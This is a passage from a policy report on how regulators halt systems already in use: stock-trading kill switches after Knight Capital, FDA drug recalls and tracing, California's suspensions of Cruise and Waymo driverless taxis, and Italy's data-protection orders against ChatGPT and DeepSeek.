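4. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
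5. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

SMARS generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, resulting in more than 4 million completed trades covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

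Knight removed a recent update, which is often a sensible repair, but doing so spread the fault to every server. The firm could have disconnected its order router, SMARS, first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Even if Knight had disconnected SMARS promptly, it would still have been left with the trades it had already completed.

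### The duty to build a means of stopping

The SEC penalized Knight under Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010 for brokerage firms with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires automatic controls to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be errors or duplicates. Firms must document their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, and to hire an independent consultant.

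Rule 15c3-5 focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. The EU's rules for computerized trading also cover orders that are already there. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it connects to. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The article has applied since January 2018 (Better Regulation, *Article 12 Kill functionality*).

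The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained the requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017). A firm can combine switches with written procedures instead of connecting one button to all its systems, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

Other articles of RTS 6 address problems that Knight had encountered:

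- **Automatic shutdown.** After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself, and only a designated employee can switch it back on.
- **Fast warnings.** Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
- **People with authority.** Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or constant contact with someone who does. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the firm's monitoring staff at all times.
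- **An orderly end.** The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. It also needs a policy for using the kill functionality and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions.
- **Testing.** Each year the firm must test its shutdown arrangements. It must also check that its systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

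RTS 6 therefore requires both an immediate way to cancel orders and a controlled way to shut down the program. Firms need both because canceling orders does not close their existing positions, and a program that keeps running could send new orders after the old ones are canceled.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026, advises regulators on how to supervise these duties. It does not bind firms, but it shows where regulators had found weaknesses. A 2024 review, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, had found that firms' controls on outgoing orders varied and were "not always robust". ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they change its kill-switch logic or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

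The guidance also covers trading algorithms from outside suppliers. A firm should be able to suspend such an algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise the firm legally responsible for stopping the algorithm might have to wait for the supplier to do it.

### Why markets are easier to halt than other services

Regulators can still act when a firm cannot or will not stop its own trading program, because all the firm's orders to an exchange pass through a system that someone else controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill functionality so that they can cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member cannot do so itself, or after a regulator suspends trading. Brokerage firms that give clients direct access to an exchange must also be able to stop those clients' orders.

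Exchanges must also honor a regulatory halt declared by the exchange that lists the stock, according to a July notice in the Federal Register (2025). This prevents trading from moving to another exchange.

Accurate clocks let an exchange fix the start of a halt precisely and identify trades made after it. EU rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (one ten-thousandth of a second) of universal time. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Texas Halts Rules Get a Minor Polish* describes rules that let an exchange backdate a halt in urgent circumstances and review the trades that followed.

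Markets also keep unusually complete records. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own logs with records from exchanges and brokers, and to do so in real time when those records are available in real time. A firm that has withdrawn its orders can use the exchange's records to check that none remain. Investigators can also use the records to reconstruct a failure in detail, as the SEC did with Knight.

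Finally, an unexecuted order is easy to cancel because the buyer and seller have not yet exchanged anything. An AI agent may leave unfinished actions with several companies that share no gateway or common record. Even in the stock market, the futures exchange was outside the main data feed in March 2020 and had to wait for a phone call.

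## Recalling medicines

A faulty medicine may already be in warehouses, pharmacies and homes across the country by the time its manufacturer learns of the problem. The company then has to find out who has it and get them to stop selling or taking it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises recalls but usually has no power to order them.

### When the FDA can compel a recall

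Most US drug recalls are formally voluntary. A company may start one on its own or at the FDA's request. *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the agency confirmed in 2017 that it could not require a recall of ordinary drugs, and that some companies could refuse its requests. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug center, later told a House subcommittee that the agency still lacked this power. She was answering a congressman's question about contaminated eye drops from India that had caused vision loss and a death, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA Official Laments to Congress*.

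Companies usually have good reasons to agree to a recall. The FDA can warn the public about a product or ask a court to let it seize the stock, and a company that leaves a dangerous drug on sale risks lawsuits. These pressures work less well on a small foreign manufacturer with few assets in the United States.

The FDA has stronger powers over two groups of medicines. The first is biological products, such as vaccines and blood products. Under a statute reproduced by the Federal Select Agent Program, the health secretary must order an immediate recall after finding that a batch presents an "imminent or substantial hazard to the public health". The order can cover a single batch and leave the rest of the product on sale. According to OpenJurist, the order must follow the federal procedure for formal agency hearings.

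The second group is controlled substances, drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people may misuse them. Congress added this power in 2018, and the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* sets out the procedure. The FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the drug would cause serious harm or death, and give the company a chance to consult. It can then order manufacturers, importers, distributors and pharmacists to stop distributing the drug immediately. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, as PolicyRisk notes. After that, the FDA may cancel the order, continue it or expand it into a recall. Only the director of the FDA's drug center or a more senior official can use this power, according to the U.S. Code.

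Under this sequence, the FDA stops new supply on preliminary evidence and leaves the harder question of retrieving products already supplied until after the hearing. The Reserve Bank of India took a similar approach to Paytm Payments Bank, starting with a ban on new customers, but the FDA's timetable is much shorter.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on March 18, 2026, would extend the controlled-substance procedure to all drugs, mostly by replacing the words "controlled substance" with "drug". It would also let the director of the FDA's biologics center issue orders, and would apply the existing import restriction to any drug under such an order. By June the bill had not left its first House committee, according to Congress Docket's *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026). A 2017 bill sought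 a similar power, so the gap in the FDA's authority is long-standing and well known.

### From hazard evaluation to recall notice

Part 7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the FDA's recall procedure. A recall can involve removing a product or correcting it where it is. In EU law, a recall of an AI system can likewise include disabling its use. If the product has never left the company's control, the removal or correction is called a "stock recovery" instead, under the definitions reproduced by Lexaris.

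A committee of FDA scientists first evaluates the health hazard. It considers whether anyone has already become ill or been injured, how serious the harm could be, how likely it is, and which people face the greatest risk. A contaminant that a healthy adult would tolerate may kill a newborn or a surgical patient. The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes:

- Class I means there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
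- Class II means the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that serious harm is a remote possibility.
- Class III means the product is unlikely to cause harm.

A company can start a recall before the FDA classifies it. The company then tells the FDA, which reviews its plan and assigns the class. This saves time when the company already knows a batch is dangerous.

The plan, or recall strategy, must specify how far down the supply chain the recall will go. The FDA calls this the depth of the recall. It depends on the hazard and how widely the company has distributed the product, according to the agency's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022). A recall to the wholesale level removes the medicine from warehouses, and one to the retail level also removes it from pharmacies. Patients are asked to check the medicine they have at home only if the recall extends to the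 consumer level. The strategy must also specify whether the public needs a warning.

The company then notifies its consignees, the businesses and people who received the product. Under regulations dating from the 1970s, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, a letter and its envelope should be marked "drug recall", preferably in bold red type, and also "urgent" if the recall is class I or class II. The notice should be brief and give lot or serial numbers so that a pharmacist can quickly identify the affected bottles. It should also explain the hazard and what to do with the product, and give recipients an easy way to report whether they have any.

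### Effectiveness checks and termination

The recalling company contacts consignees again to verify that they received the notice and acted on it, since they may not have opened the letter. The FDA helps where necessary. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the company to visit, telephone or write, and its *Recall strategy* section lists five levels of checking. The last column of the table below applies them to an imaginary recall with 400 consignees.

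| Level | Share of consignees to contact | Number out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 percent | 400 |
| B | More than 10 but less than 100 percent, decided case by case | 41 to 399 |
| C | 10 percent | 40 |
| D | 2 percent | 8 |
| E | No checks | 0 |

The level chosen affects how likely a check is to find consignees who ignored the recall notice. If 20 of the 400 consignees had ignored it, a Level A check should find all of them, while a Level D check of eight randomly chosen consignees would miss all 20 about two times in three. A small sample can reveal that a recall has failed badly, but it cannot be relied on to find the few pharmacies that still have the product on their shelves.

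The company also sends the FDA regular status reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these include the number of consignees that the company notified, how many replied and how many did not, how much product each consignee returned or corrected, the results of the effectiveness checks and the expected completion date. The FDA can also ask for the names of consignees that did not reply. With this information, it can see where a recall is failing. The Indian telecommunications rules provide no such information about shutdowns because they do not require operators to report back.

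A recall ends when the FDA determines that the company has made all reasonable efforts to carry out the recall strategy, and when it is reasonable to assume that the company has removed or corrected the product to a degree that suits the hazard. The company does not have to recover every bottle, which would often be impossible because patients may already have taken the medicine or thrown it away.

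For the same reason, the share of a product that comes back is a poor measure of success on its own. If a company sold 10,000 bottles and recovered 3,000, patients might have finished the other 7,000 before the recall began, or might still be taking them. Effectiveness checks only partly resolve this uncertainty, because they measure whether consignees received the notice and acted on it. Checking is hardest at the consumer level, where the danger from a remaining bottle is greatest. The FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* says that a company may be unable to check a recall that extends to consumers.

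### Tracing packages already sold

A company can notify only the consignees it knows about. It usually knows which wholesalers bought its medicine, but a wholesaler may have sold the packages to hundreds of pharmacies or to another wholesaler. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each business in this chain to keep records linking it to the next.

Under the U.S. Code, every package of a covered prescription drug carries a barcode that encodes the drug's product number, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiration date. When the package changes owners, the seller gives the buyer a record of the product, the date and the names and addresses of both businesses. Both keep this information for at least six years. Since November 27, 2023, the law has required them to exchange it electronically and to identify each package, though the FDA gave businesses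 extra time to comply.

There is no central database of these sales. FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024) recommends that each business control its own data and answer requests from its own records. An authority looking for a contaminated lot would therefore work along the chain:

1. It asks the manufacturer which wholesalers bought packages from the lot.
2. It asks those wholesalers which pharmacies or other wholesalers bought them next.
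3. It asks the pharmacies for their purchase records, and they quarantine any packages still in stock.

Under the U.S. Code, manufacturers, wholesalers and repackagers must answer an official request within 24 hours, and pharmacies within two business days. The FDA can set a different deadline to suit the circumstances. If each business in this example took all the time allowed, the search would take about four days, or longer if it ran over a weekend or the packages had passed through several wholesalers.

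The FDA's guidance gives manufacturers and wholesalers one business day to reply, but since November 2023 the statute has required a reply within 24 hours. A reply to a request made on a Friday evening would be due on Saturday under the statute but on Monday under the guidance. The statute should prevail because the guidance is not binding, but a company that relied on the guidance could reply two days late during the recall of a dangerous medicine.

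The FDA prefers separate databases, which protect commercial secrets because no company has to give its customer list to competitors or a central operator. But the authority has to assemble the chain itself, and one missing or inaccurate record can break it. Until November 2023, sellers had to pass on a product's full sales history with each sale. Businesses must now be able to gather that history when someone with authority asks for it.

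Errors can arise even when everyone is honest. Wholesalers handle sealed cases that contain many packages, and opening each case to scan them would take a long time, so the FDA lets a buyer rely on the manufacturer's list of the serial numbers inside if the seal is intact. The list may still be wrong. In one FDA example, the records show ten bottles but only nine arrive. The buyer should resolve such a discrepancy within ten business days and not sell the affected product in the meantime.

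The law also requires businesses to act without waiting for an official to ask. If a manufacturer, wholesaler or pharmacy determines that a product is counterfeit, stolen or dangerously unfit for sale, it must quarantine the product. It must then notify the FDA and any immediate trading partners that may have received the product within 24 hours, according to the U.S. Code.

Small pharmacies remain a weak point in the system. On August 6, 2026, the FDA extended their exemption from some of the newer requirements by a year, to November 27, 2027 (ArentFox Schiff, *A Refill on Relief*). The exemption covers pharmacies whose parent company has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians (FDA, *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*). These pharmacies must still keep or have access to transaction records and investigate suspect products. NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up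 on DSCSA* (2026) reported that more than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers responded to an FDA survey of their ability to trace packages electronically.

The tracing duties end at the pharmacy, because the law does not count dispensing a prescription as a "transaction". To reach patients, a pharmacist has to search prescription records. If the records don't show which lot each person received, the pharmacist may have to contact everyone who got the drug during a certain period. The Act also excludes nonprescription medicines, blood for transfusion and some intravenous fluids. Even with these gaps, an authority can trace a medicine much further than the weights of an open AI model, since anyone who downloads the weights can make untraceable copies.

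### The suspension of phenformin

Officials recalling a medicine must consider what will happen to the people who depend on it, even if they can find every package. In 1977 the US government faced this problem with phenformin, a pill that controlled blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes. The drug could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those affected.

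In October 1976 the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended removing phenformin from the market. The Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned for its suspension the following April. On May 6 the FDA began the ordinary procedure for withdrawing approval of the drug, which could take another six to twelve months. The agency estimated that between 10 and 700 people could die in that time.

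Federal law offered a faster route. If the health secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", he can suspend a drug's approval immediately and offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing afterwards. The statute forbids him to delegate that decision, which limits the use of a drastic power but adds work at the top of a large department. Secretary Joseph Califano received the petition in April, the FDA held a public hearing in May, and he issued the order on July 25, the first time a secretary had used the power.

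Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the order. They argued that Congress had reserved the power for emergencies, that much of the evidence was too old to show an imminent danger, and that clearer warning labels might reduce the risk. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), the District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the suspension. It held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the ordinary withdrawal procedure was enough to make a hazard imminent, even without a sudden crisis. The court also accepted that old data could support a new finding, since the FDA said it had established the size of the risk only after re-evaluating the data that spring.

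The FDA estimated the number of deaths at between 4 and 60 a month, and the court acknowledged that respectable scientists disagreed about the drug. It decided only that the doctors and patients were unlikely to prove the order arbitrary, without settling the scientific dispute. It also refused the government's request to end the case without a trial. The secretary could therefore act under an "imminent hazard" test before the science was certain, much as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had found the cause of the crashes.

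Califano allowed 90 days to wind down the market for phenformin. His criteria for an imminent hazard included the risk to existing patients of losing the drug at once and the steps they would need to take to switch treatments. The FDA's estimates imply that about 370,000 people were taking phenformin. Patients who lost it suddenly could have had uncontrolled blood sugar until a doctor helped them change their diet or start insulin. He also planned a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

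The doctors and patients objected to this plan too, because the statute provided for immediate suspension and contained no provision for a delay or a limited supply. The court replied that under the statute the secretary "may" suspend approval immediately, so he could also arrange "an orderly withdrawal". It found his concern for both groups of patients "eminently reasonable".

At the FDA's estimated rate, between 12 and 180 people would have died during the three-month delay if everyone had kept taking phenformin. Some patients presumably switched early, which would have reduced the number of deaths. Califano had to weigh these deaths against the harm from taking the drug away from everyone at once, and no one knew with any confidence how large either was.

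Congress addressed the same conflict in the 2018 controlled-substance law. If the FDA determines that recalling a drug would create a greater health risk than leaving it in use, its amended order cannot include a recall. Someone who depends on an opioid may suffer severe withdrawal or turn to a more dangerous street drug if the supply stops. But the initial order to stop distribution comes before this assessment, so patients could still face a sudden shortage while the FDA decides.

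## Taking driverless cars off the road

A company that runs driverless taxis knows where each car is and can send instructions to all of them at once, whereas a drug company may need days to find out who has a contaminated batch of medicine. California has ordered driverless car companies off some or all of its roads several times. These orders show how a government can halt autonomous systems that the public already uses.

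### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need. At the time, it could respond formally only by suspending or revoking a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. The DMV considered that too drastic and instead arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

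On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car had detected a person but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull over. She was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the lane, but with someone under the car, the safe response was to stay still. Cruise had programmed a controlled stop as a safety measure, but it depended on the car classifying the crash correctly.

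On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for driverless testing with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds:

- The cars were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- Its conduct made testing on public roads an unreasonable risk.
- The safety of people on the road required an immediate suspension.

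The order had no end date. The DMV told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and let it continue testing with a safety driver in the car. The DMV's statement did not cover trips already under way, unlike the FAA order that let 737 MAX aircraft finish their flights.

Cruise went further than the order required and paused its driverless taxis in every market, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In November 2023 it also recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and GM later stopped funding it.

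### The dispute over withheld information

The DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the crash, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents.

According to a summary by Cruise, when its staff met officials on October 3, they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to deceive. The Assembly's briefing paper records a more serious claim, that Cruise paused the video before the dragging began.

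The law firm was not a disinterested investigator. Its clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report did not cover GM's internal discussions, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out. He also noted that Cruise did mention the dragging in a 30-day report to the federal road safety regulator.

The regulation the DMV cited covers misrepresentation of "any information related to safety" and does not mention intent. On that wording, the DMV could act without deciding whether anyone had meant to mislead it. It also had separate safety grounds for the suspension. Still, the dispute shows that a regulator can depend heavily on a company whose service it may have to halt, because the car's cameras and sensors often hold the best record of a crash.

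### The minimal risk condition

Cutting power to a driverless car in traffic would leave it without steering or in the way of other cars. Engineers therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition", which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for vehicle testing defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

The manoeuvre that brings the car there is called the fallback. It begins when the driving system fails or when the car leaves its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and times of day its makers designed it for. A remote worker or a lost communication link can also trigger it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for public deployment requires the manufacturer to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure. The car should move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes where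 practicable, and it may keep driving until it reaches a suitable place.

An earlier crash shows the danger of skipping the fallback. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the Assembly's briefing paper, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could have mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The software stopped immediately, while the car was still moving. In the Cruise crash, the software kept control of the car but carried out the wrong manoeuvre.

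The DMV's definition is about the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a lane may meet the definition and still block an ambulance, and the problem is much more serious when many cars stop at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed.

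This usually worked. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes a company statement that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a sharp rise in requests created a backlog, so some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had enough remote staff for occasional difficulties, but not for a whole fleet needing help at once.

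The Assembly's briefing paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the number of cars was probably lower because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

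City officials had no reliable way to get the cars moved. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie began texting the company's chief executive. In one message, reproduced in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), he reported a car blocking a fire truck at 5:46 p.m. The texts continued for three hours. Lurie later said he had asked the chief executive to get the cars off the road immediately and that the company "complied", according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

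Waymo complied with Mayor Lurie's request and suspended its service until the next afternoon. The request depended on Lurie having the right phone number, and it was not a halt order, since he cited no legal power and Waymo could have refused.

### Emergency geofencing

California had already passed a law that would provide a better channel. Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a car's software can treat as closed. The duty took effect on July 1, 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) confirms. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the procedure works as follows:

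1. An emergency official tells a driverless car company that he or she wishes to begin sending messages. The company has 30 business days to provide all the information needed to send them and to make sure that it can receive and respond to them.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies the area, for example by street address, intersection or coordinates. It also specifies how long the cars must stay away.
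3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The restriction lasts for the stated period, which an official can extend.

The law allows emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders, among others, to send these messages. Under the DMV's rules, first responders include firefighters and ambulance crews. Officials can send a message when a sudden event requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The statute does not require them to get a superior's approval, which is useful at a fire but makes misuse easier.

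The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but neither the statute nor the rules set a deadline for the last car to leave or require the company to confirm that the area is clear. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars inside the zone must exit and that others may not enter. A violation can lead to a restricted or suspended permit. The DMV's draft rules had imposed wider duties, but the department cut them back after commenters objected that they went beyond the statute, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025).

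The law does not prescribe a technical format for the channel either. Officials can use any "commonly available communication methods", so those in a city with several driverless car companies may need to learn several procedures. The law also does not specify how a company should recognize a genuine message. Authentication was a central concern in the American procedure for mobile phone shutdowns, which includes a step for it. Because a company has only two minutes to respond, it would need to arrange passwords or approved contacts in advance.

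Geofencing can keep more cars from arriving at a fire, but it may not move a car that is already stuck. The law therefore requires a telephone line for emergency officials, with staff who answer within 30 seconds, and a voice link in most driverless cars. The remote staff must be able to immobilize a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. These measures might have helped more than a geofence in December 2025, because many cars were waiting on congested streets for remote staff.

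It is unclear whether any official has yet sent an emergency geofencing message. California has also considered stricter deadlines for clearing stalled cars. The California State Assembly's *SB 1246* analysis describes a 2026 bill that would allow five minutes to move an obstructing car that can still drive, and 30 minutes if it needs a tow truck or staff on site. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that the state would fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

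### Banning Waymo from freeways

The DMV's new rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, also gave it alternatives to suspending a permit. It can now reduce the number of cars, bar them from particular areas or types of road, shorten their operating hours, or require a person in each car. Normally it must give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before the DMV finishes investigating.

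The DMV used the narrower power against Waymo on November 11, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another had apparently tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18, and Waymo had taken corrective action. Because the failures recurred, the department had reason not to rely on another promised fix.

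Waymo said no one was hurt in the incident on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV could act before anyone was hurt because the test concerns what is likely to happen. Its order banned Waymo's taxis from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. Like Cruise before it, Waymo went beyond California's order, taking its cars off freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

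The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The company can request a hearing within five days of receiving such an order, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction continues in the meantime. The DMV's director or another DMV employee conducts the hearing, so this first review is no more independent than the Indian committees that review internet shutdowns.

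### Why these orders worked

Cruise and Waymo ran their own fleets, so the DMV could reach every car in a fleet through the company that ran it. This will be harder with privately owned driverless cars. If the DMV suspends a manufacturer's permit, DMV rules require the manufacturer to notify every owner and stop deploying affected cars with the driving feature enabled. A manufacturer that cannot disable the feature remotely would have to rely on owners to stop using it.

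The permit gave the DMV leverage that the FDA lacks over most medicines. A company whose permit is suspended must satisfy the DMV before it can resume. The DMV also cannot renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it has the required emergency telephone line and vehicle controls.

Carrying out an order quickly requires a live link to each car. California's rules require companies to monitor driverless cars continuously over a redundant communications network, and to explain what a car will do if the link fails. A car that loses its link must be able to stop safely by itself, since a remote command may never arrive.

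The minimal risk condition gives engineers a defined state to aim for, and AI agents working in software generally have no equivalent. A car parked away from traffic can usually stay there until someone collects it. The definition would be more useful if it also covered the people around the car, because the pedestrian under the Cruise car and the ambulance behind a stalled Waymo each needed the car to stop differently.

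## Suspension powers in force over AI: data protection orders and the EU AI Act

European regulators issued the first halt orders against chatbots under data protection law, which covers any service that handles personal data. They could not suspend a permit, as California did with Cruise, because a chatbot needs none to operate in Europe. The European Union later added powers specifically for AI, which it has been able to use against the developers of large models since August 2026.

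### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT. The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to offer any justification for the alleged infringements.

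The Garante's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its final decision in the case, describes the grounds, which included the use of personal data to train the model, the false information that ChatGPT sometimes gave about people, and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users aged 13 and over. The authority suspected that OpenAI was breaking the law and did not have to find that the chatbot had injured anyone.

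The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an urgency procedure, without explaining why the matter could not wait for the full board. The board ratified it nine days later, on April 8, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). By contrast, an emergency shutdown order in India lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

The order formally limited data processing, but OpenAI could not answer a question without processing what the user had typed, so the limit amounted to a ban on ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

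OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their IP address, so the company did not have to identify anyone. This method suited the order, which protected people in Italy regardless of citizenship. The American order of June 2026 depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

Blocking users by location did not stop all processing of data about people in Italy. A user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about someone in Rome, and the model would process that person's data. The block also applied only to OpenAI's own service, so Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy.

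On April 11 the Garante set out the measures OpenAI had to take by April 30 to have the order suspended, according to the authority's *ChatGPT* press release. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, give people ways to object to the use of their data and to have false information corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. The authority allowed more time for a full age-verification system.

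ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days before the deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists some of the changes: an online form for opting out, a longer privacy policy that people could read before registering, and a "welcome back" page with links to the new information.

OpenAI met these conditions in 17 days, mostly with forms and notices. It did not have to retrain the model or stop it from making false statements about people. OpenAI could therefore restore the service quickly, but the order also ended before anyone had settled the harder questions. The Garante continued its investigation and issued its final decision 19 months after the emergency order.

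### The effect on Italian programmers

The block gave researchers a rare chance to measure what happens when a government suddenly removes an AI service. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, on the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced programmers across Europe equally, such as a weekend.

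Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries, used to estimate what would probably have happened without the ban. Use of tools for getting around the block rose significantly in Italy. They concluded that users quickly found ways around the restriction but lost working time while doing so.

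A fall of half seems too large for a four-month-old product, two days is a short period, and code posted to GitHub is an imperfect measure of work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers covering more than 36,000 users, found that output briefly rose among less experienced users, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence on circumvention does not depend on the GitHub data and fits what usually happens when governments block websites. Blocking by location mainly stops people who are unwilling or unable to spend a few minutes getting around it.

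### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

OpenAI cooperated with Italy, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, initially did not. In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the answer wholly inadequate and on January 30 ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

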